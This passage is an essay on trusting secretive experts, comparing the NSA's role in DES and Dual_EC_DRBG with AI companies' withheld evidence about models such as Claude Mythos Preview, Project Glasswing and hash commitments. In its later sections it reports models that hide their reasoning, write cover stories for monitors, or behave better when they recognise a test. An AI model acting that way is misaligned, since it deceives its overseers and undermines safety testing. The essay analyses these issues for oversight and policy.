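| 95% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 50% | 95% | 1.9 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 |

An expert's competence can't make up for dishonesty. If an expert notices every flaw in a design but would admit to only half of them, their assurance that the design is sound can at most double the odds that it is.

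This is why it makes sense to judge experts claim by claim. "The S-boxes are sound" combines at least two claims. The first is that the designers knew of no accidental flaw that the Soviet Union might exploit. The NSA was highly competent to judge this and had strong reasons to protect American banks, so its assurance was good evidence. The second is that the NSA had no backdoor of its own. The NSA would have denied having one either way, so its denial was not evidence. IBM's assurance was better evidence on this point, because a company that sold computers to banks had a great deal to lose from a backdoor. But if the NSA had supplied some of the S-box entries, IBM might not have recognised a backdoor in them.

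An organisation can be more competent in some subjects than in others, so its reputation for one kind of work is a poor reason to trust it on the rest. The NSA was excellent at ciphers, but it misjudged how quickly the world would adopt encryption and made serious mistakes in the Clipper chip's escrow system.

Honesty is harder to observe, but an outsider can judge it from the same people's other statements, where those can be checked. The NSA's claims about its legal powers did badly by this standard, as did Admiral Inman's 1979 denial that the agency had intervened in the development of DES. In its favor, the agency admitted in 1994 that it had missed a flaw in SHA.

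Experts may be less honest about claims they stand to gain from, so their interest should be assessed for each claim, not as part of their general character. The NSA's warning to IBM about Soviet eavesdropping deserved more belief than its advice about the key, because only the advice could help the agency read more messages.

### Belief and action

The official can accept that the NSA knows something important without believing its claims. Tuchman had told the workshop that the design principles were classified, and it was reasonable to infer that the secrecy protected real knowledge. To conclude that the S-boxes were sound, the official also has to trust the NSA's honesty. The decision to use DES depends further on the alternatives and on who the enemy is.

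Arnon Keren, a critic of Zagzebski, points out that a person who disagrees with an expert can suspend belief, which at least avoids error. Zagzebski answers that the expert can suspend belief too, so a person can still do best by copying the expert. Neither option settles what the bank should do, because it has to send its transfers on Monday whether or not the official has made up her mind.

Suppose someone choosing encryption for a bank puts the chance of a backdoor in DES at 18 percent. Thieves could use the backdoor only if the secret got out. If the chance of that is 1 in 20, the risk to the bank is about 1 percent. Her alternatives are to send transfers unprotected or to buy a competing product with a secret algorithm. If she thinks a thief has a 30 percent chance of breaking the competing product, she should choose DES. A foreign ministry trying to hide its messages from the United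 States should reject DES, even if it agrees with all her estimates, because the United States would already know about any backdoor. The ministry therefore faces the full 18 percent risk, plus the risk from DES's short key.

The critics' suspicion of the S-boxes was mistaken but reasonable. They knew that an agency with a strong motive had been involved, that someone had constructed the tables deliberately, and that nobody would say why. Going further, by announcing that the NSA had sabotaged the cipher or by replacing the tables with random ones, would have been unreasonable. Diffie first responded, in 1975, by asking for the reasons and for more testing, which was about right.

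Users could also protect themselves without knowing whether their suspicions were correct. Triple DES addresses the short key, but Schneier dates that proposal to 1985, too late for an official choosing equipment in 1977. It is also a poor defence against a backdoor in the S-boxes, because all three layers use the same tables. A better defence is to encrypt the message again with an unrelated cipher under an independent key, so that someone who can break one layer must still break the other. If the second cipher turns out to be useless, the bank has wasted some money and time but is no worse protected than before.

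The official could also have bought equipment that let the bank replace the cipher later, avoiding the expense that made banks resist a successor to DES in 1987. She could have kept using couriers for anything that had to stay secret for decades.

Precautions like these would have had a small downside in the case of DES, where the fear of a backdoor was apparently groundless, but users who avoided Dual_EC_DRBG almost certainly escaped a real backdoor.

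Schneier recalls that the first academic cryptographers began their careers by trying to break DES or to understand the NSA's changes to it. If they had all deferred to the agency, nobody outside it would have learned how to check its judgment. Their suspicion therefore had a benefit that no single user could have produced alone. When NIST asked for a successor to DES in 1997, it received 15 submissions from 10 countries, and it chose a Belgian design after two years of analysis and debate.

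## What the cases imply for secrecy about AI

Both sides of the argument about secrecy in AI research cite the NSA. Some treat the agency as proof that a closed group can stay far ahead of everyone else, and estimate that it is about 30 years ahead of published cryptography. Sceptics find that estimate absurd, and one offered to bet against it at 15 to 1. They think a lead of three years is possible across the field, and perhaps ten in an area that few academics study.

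The known cases fit the sceptics' view better, although a longer lead may still be hidden. The 16-year lead concerned a single attack, which IBM's designers also knew. Outsiders had described the backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG before the standard came out, although it sometimes appears on lists of NSA leads.

The lead of today's AI companies is easier to confirm. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. Outsiders can therefore confirm part of the lead for themselves, because anyone with the training can check a proof without seeing the model.

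Other writers use the NSA as a warning. They often start from an essay by Kantrowitz (1989), who took from the physicist Niels Bohr the idea that openness is a democracy's best weapon, even though it also informs adversaries. Later writers added that a secret organisation's early successes eventually become public and earn it trust, while its current failures stay hidden, so people keep supporting it after secrecy has begun to do harm. This fits the NSA fairly well. Coppersmith's 1994 paper improved the NSA's reputation about a decade before the agency supplied the constants for Dual_EC_DRBG. But there is little sign that secrecy had made its cryptographers worse at their jobs, and the agency's self-interest explains Dual_EC_DRBG better than a decline in their skill does.

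### GPT-2 and MIRI

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continued whatever text a user typed, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. Two graduate students published their own copy in August. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The fear looks exaggerated for GPT-2, although OpenAI had presented the delay as a precaution and an experiment.

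The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to avoid disaster from advanced AI, went further. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep its new research secret by default, because the results might help others build dangerous systems sooner. Two years later it reported that this research had largely failed and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus.

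The bank official in 1977 could reasonably infer from IBM's silence that IBM knew something valuable. MIRI's silence didn't justify the same inference, because an organisation that keeps everything secret by default will be just as quiet about a failure. Donors were right to trust MIRI to be honest, since it volunteered the bad news, but those who took its secrecy as a sign of important results were mistaken.

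### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available, because the model was so good at breaking into computers. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier, 2026) reports that roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, got access instead through Project Glasswing. They were to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model.

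*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical report, claimed that the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working attacks on them. It also claimed that the model had found thousands of flaws of high or critical severity. The report withheld nearly all the details because more than 99 percent of the flaws had no patch yet and a description would have helped attackers. Readers can see that this is a good reason without trusting Anthropic.

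The report did describe a few flaws that maintainers had already fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another, 17 years old, let anyone on the internet take full control of certain FreeBSD servers. Carlini and colleagues also had the model attack known flaws in part of the Firefox browser, without some of its outer defences. The model produced 181 working attacks, while the company's previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts. Outsiders could check the OpenBSD and FreeBSD flaws, which were strong evidence that the model could do such work but little evidence about the thousands of other flaws.

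### How a hash commitment works

To give readers something firmer, Carlini and colleagues published 15 hash commitments to reports and attack programs that they were keeping secret. A commitment works like this:

1. The author writes a document, computes its hash, and publishes only the hash.
2. Once secrecy is no longer necessary, the author publishes the document.
3. Anyone can hash the document and confirm that the result matches.

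The arithmetic of Williamson's key exchange can illustrate a commitment with small numbers. To commit to the number 7, the author publishes 17, the remainder when 5^7 is divided by 23. No other exponent from 1 to 22 leaves 17, so the author cannot switch to a different number later. But anyone can try all 22 exponents and quickly find the 7. A real hash function makes this search infeasible if the document is hard to guess. Anyone could still uncover a commitment to the bare word "yes" or "no" by trying both. Ellis told senders to pad stereotyped messages with random material for the same reason.

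Anthropic could have cheated only by finding two documents with the same hash. With the 224-bit hash it used, that would take about 2^112 attempts, far more than anyone can make. An opened commitment therefore proves that the document existed in the same form when the hash was published. GCHQ had no such proof in 1997. If it could have published a hash of Cocks's note in a newspaper in 1973, nobody could have doubted the note's date.

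An unopened commitment proves almost nothing about the contents. Carlini and colleagues admit in a footnote that the files "could be empty". A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that a hidden attack works. Opening a commitment reveals only what the document contains. Readers must still find out whether the flaw is real and how serious it is, and 15 examples that the company chose cannot show what the other thousands are like.

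An author can also commit to many documents and reveal only the flattering ones. For example, someone who publishes separate hashes of "shares will rise" and "shares will fall" can later reveal whichever prediction came true. Anthropic guarded against this by promising to reveal all 15 of its documents, each within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. Documents about flaws it had reported by 7 April were therefore due by 20 August.

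It is hard to tell how many of the 15 commitments Anthropic has opened. The April report still shows the hashes and notes no edit after 9 April. Some of the flaws behind them have probably become public. Anthropic promised in the report to give details of a flaw in a "memory-safe" virtual machine monitor, a program that separates customers sharing a cloud computer. It has since listed a flaw in Firecracker, a monitor of this kind, that fits the description, and a FreeBSD flaw that seems to match another promise. But readers need the original file to open a commitment, and Anthropic's later records cannot replace it because they use a different format and a longer hash.

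### What became of the flaws

Anthropic replaced this one-off list in May with a public ledger, which held 7,349 commitments by 2 November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each hash covers a standard record of one flaw, including the steps to reproduce it. The company never removes a hash, and marks the ones it withdraws, so it cannot quietly drop its mistakes. The dates are less reliable, because they come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared. A copy of the ledger saved by an outsider is better evidence of the date.

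The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes with the ledger gives these totals for all its Claude models:

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has been the most persistent critic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, alongside 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the two sets of figures and finds both correct. The 217 are the entries that the ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every flaw for which a maintainer has released a repair, whether or not the maintainer replied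 to Anthropic.

The fixes amount to 12 percent of the flaws that Anthropic reported, or under 2 percent of the candidates. The higher figure is fairer to the maintainers, who can't fix flaws nobody has told them about, but the lower one better shows how much of the original claim outsiders have been able to test. More than 30,000 candidates are not in the ledger.

The firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only a sixth of the candidates, and Anthropic sends the ones it thinks most serious first. It also sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without this check, in some cases because they had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Stenberg had analysed 34 of them by early November and found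 that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Curl is only one project, but Anthropic did not hire Stenberg to review the reports.

The severity ratings follow a similar pattern. In April the outside reviewers had agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89 percent of 198 cases, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that, if this rate held, they had over a thousand more critical flaws. By November overall agreement across 1,868 cases was still 88 percent. But the firms agreed with only 170 (56 percent) of Claude's 302 critical ratings, so the forecast was probably too high. The firms did rate 1,411 findings high or critical, which makes the broader claim of "thousands" believable. Maintainers rated flaws less severely than Claude did. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among flaws rated by both, Claude called 91.5 percent high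 or critical and maintainers 51.3 percent.

VulnCheck also argues that the danger was overstated, since attackers have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. This is weak evidence, because attackers will rarely use flaws that a company hides until someone has fixed them, however dangerous they were.

In June Schneier complained of "something fishy about the data" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). Some of the confusion came from tallies that didn't agree. In September Garrity found 421 fixes on the dashboard but 202 in the ledger. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after finding that many of its reports were duplicates. The correction suggests that Anthropic was honest, but also that it hadn't been careful enough earlier.

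The critics have interests too. Cornelißen, who runs a small flaw-finding service, points out that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities. He says maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80 percent of his service's 120 reports because his team checks each report before sending it.

None of this covers the flaws Anthropic's partners found in their own products. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives a total of at least 129,000 verified flaws for the whole project. Outsiders cannot check that total, but they can count patches. In its first progress report, in May, Anthropic said that one partner's latest release contained over five times as many patches as usual.

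People who trusted Anthropic in April about what the model could do were right. Its claims about numbers and severity deserved more caution, and most of them are still untested.

### The attack on HAWK and IBM's silence

In July, Anthropic instead published two attacks on cryptographic algorithms in full. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found both with little human help, at a cost of about $100,000 each.

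The first attack was against HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review in a competition run by NIST, and the model took 60 hours to find a hidden symmetry in its mathematics. This cut the work of breaking the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. That version exists only as a target for codebreakers, and the full-sized versions remain impractical to attack. But HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as strong as its designers intended.

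The second attack was against a seven-round version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES and usually has ten rounds. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack, but still needs 2^105 chosen messages, which nobody will ever collect. The model spent about a week on the idea, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it worked.

IBM's designers knew of an attack in 1974 and kept it secret for twenty years because it worked against many ciphers. The attack on HAWK, by contrast, works only against that scheme, which nobody uses yet. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, consulted the US government and industry, and then published it. Anthropic gave up very little by publishing, and the competition HAWK was entered in existed to find such weaknesses.

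The HAWK finding probably would not have stayed secret for long. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already proved that a symmetry of this kind would weaken HAWK, so anyone with a good enough model knew where to look. In software too, Garrity found that by September maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them. IBM's secret lasted because so few people could have rediscovered it. If several companies have models that can search the same code or literature, a flaw may stay secret for only weeks, and each week of silence leaves users exposed to whoever finds it next. Anthropic plans to shorten its disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

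The July publication doesn't show what Anthropic would do with an attack on a cipher that banks rely on, a question the company raises but leaves open. Such an attack would be much more like IBM's, except that replacing a cipher takes years, while patching a program can take days.

### Three claims that AI companies make

An AI company that withholds its evidence may claim that a model is too dangerous to release, that a model is safe enough to release, or that the company can't show the evidence. These claims deserve different amounts of trust under the criteria that worked for the NSA's claims.

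A company that calls its model dangerous is speaking partly against its own interest, because it earns less from a model it withholds. But the claim is also good publicity, and VulnCheck wondered whether Glasswing was mainly a marketing campaign. Outsiders can confirm part of such a claim, as they could with the NSA's claim to have found a flaw in SHA, because the flaws are real and eventually become public. They can't confirm whether attackers would have done great damage with Mythos Preview in April, because that is hypothetical. Biham and Shamir's work eventually let everyone test the S-boxes, but a forecast of harm that leads a company to withhold its model may never get such a test, since the absence of a disaster could mean either that the forecast was wrong or that the precaution worked.

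A company's claim that its AI is safe deserves less trust, because the company profits if people believe it and outsiders can refute it but never fully confirm it. People mainly doubted the NSA's honesty about its ciphers, but with AI companies there is good reason to doubt competence as well. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Researchers have no reliable technical way to control these models, and some of the models hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. An honest company could therefore vouch for a dangerous model because its tests had missed the danger.

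These employees are also withholding reasons, since they are anonymous and readers can't see the test results behind their fears. The article also can't show what share of the staff agrees with them. But they have seen the models, and they presumably gain when their employers sell more, so the warning runs against their financial interest. That makes it better evidence than the same warning from a competitor. It also shows that a company's assurance may not reflect the view of its own experts.

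Whether a company has good reason to withhold its evidence depends on what the evidence is. Nobody should publish a working attack on unpatched software. Most evidence of safety is less dangerous to publish, because a description of the tests a model passed, the tests it failed and the incidents it caused inside the company would rarely help a criminal. A developer may still want to keep test questions secret so that later models don't learn the answers. But if an honest company could safely publish most of the evidence, refusing to publish any of it should count against the company, as the silence about Dual_EC_DRBG's constants counted against the NSA.

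Hash commitments can help here too. A company could commit to its test results before deciding whether to release a model, which would stop it from rewriting them after an accident. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a more ambitious scheme for checking compliance with future international agreements on AI. Devices on a data centre's cables would hash everything that enters or leaves it, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any hash.

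### Inspection by the UK AI Security Institute

A company with good reason not to publish its evidence can still show it to a third party. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests companies' models, sometimes before release. In 2024, it and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Claude before they were released. The institute employs its own specialists and runs its own experiments, so unlike the Senate staff in 1978, it doesn't have to take the developer's word on technical questions. In that respect it is closer to the 1996 review. But companies grant access voluntarily and choose which models the institute sees.

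This arrangement supports claims of danger better than claims of safety. If a model breaks into a practice network set up by the institute's staff, it can break into networks of that kind. But a model that passes a safety test may have recognised the test and behaved better than it would elsewhere. Suppose a safe model always passes and a dangerous one passes 80 percent of the time because it recognises the test. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by only 1/0.8, or 1.25. The five Skipjack reviewers had a similar problem, since a cipher could pass their tests and still contain a hidden backdoor, but the cipher's behaviour did not depend on whether it was being tested.

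Unreleased AI models also differ from secret ciphers because a company may put them to work, whereas a cipher does nothing while it sits in a safe. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most alarming security incidents, including a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." An inspector who sees models only just before release will miss this risk.

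### Whether to defer

The case for deferring is strongest when a company warns of danger and asks for a short delay. A hospital's head of security who believed Anthropic in April would have installed updates faster and searched for flaws with the models already on sale, as Carlini and colleagues advised. If the warning was exaggerated, the hospital wasted some money on precautions that were sensible anyway, whereas ignoring a true warning would have left patients' records open to attack. The public temporarily lost the use of one model, and the reasons for secrecy would cease to apply as maintainers fixed the flaws.

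Deferring does more harm if the delay has no end. According to Mills, people inside and outside the companies are debating whether to keep the most advanced models for internal use only. If the models were kept internal, a warning of danger would also be an argument for letting a few companies keep the most powerful technology to themselves. Those companies would gain a great deal from being believed, so claims of danger would need as much scrutiny as claims of safety.

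There is some reason to defer to AI developers even on safety. Outsiders who overrule a developer's engineers on how to train or monitor a model could make the same kind of mistake as the critics who wanted random S-boxes, because the engineers have seen evidence the outsiders haven't.

But engineering expertise doesn't settle how much risk to accept, just as the price of a key-search machine didn't depend on secret knowledge of codebreaking. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and a company's skill at training models gives outsiders no reason to dismiss that fear. Waiting for vindication is also a poor policy when the first clear proof that a model was unsafe might be a disaster. A bank that distrusted DES could add a second cipher, but people who distrust a company's assurance about a powerful model have no similar protection, because the model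 could harm them even if they don't use it. They have good grounds to refuse to take that assurance on trust, and to ask that someone independent of the company see the evidence before the release.
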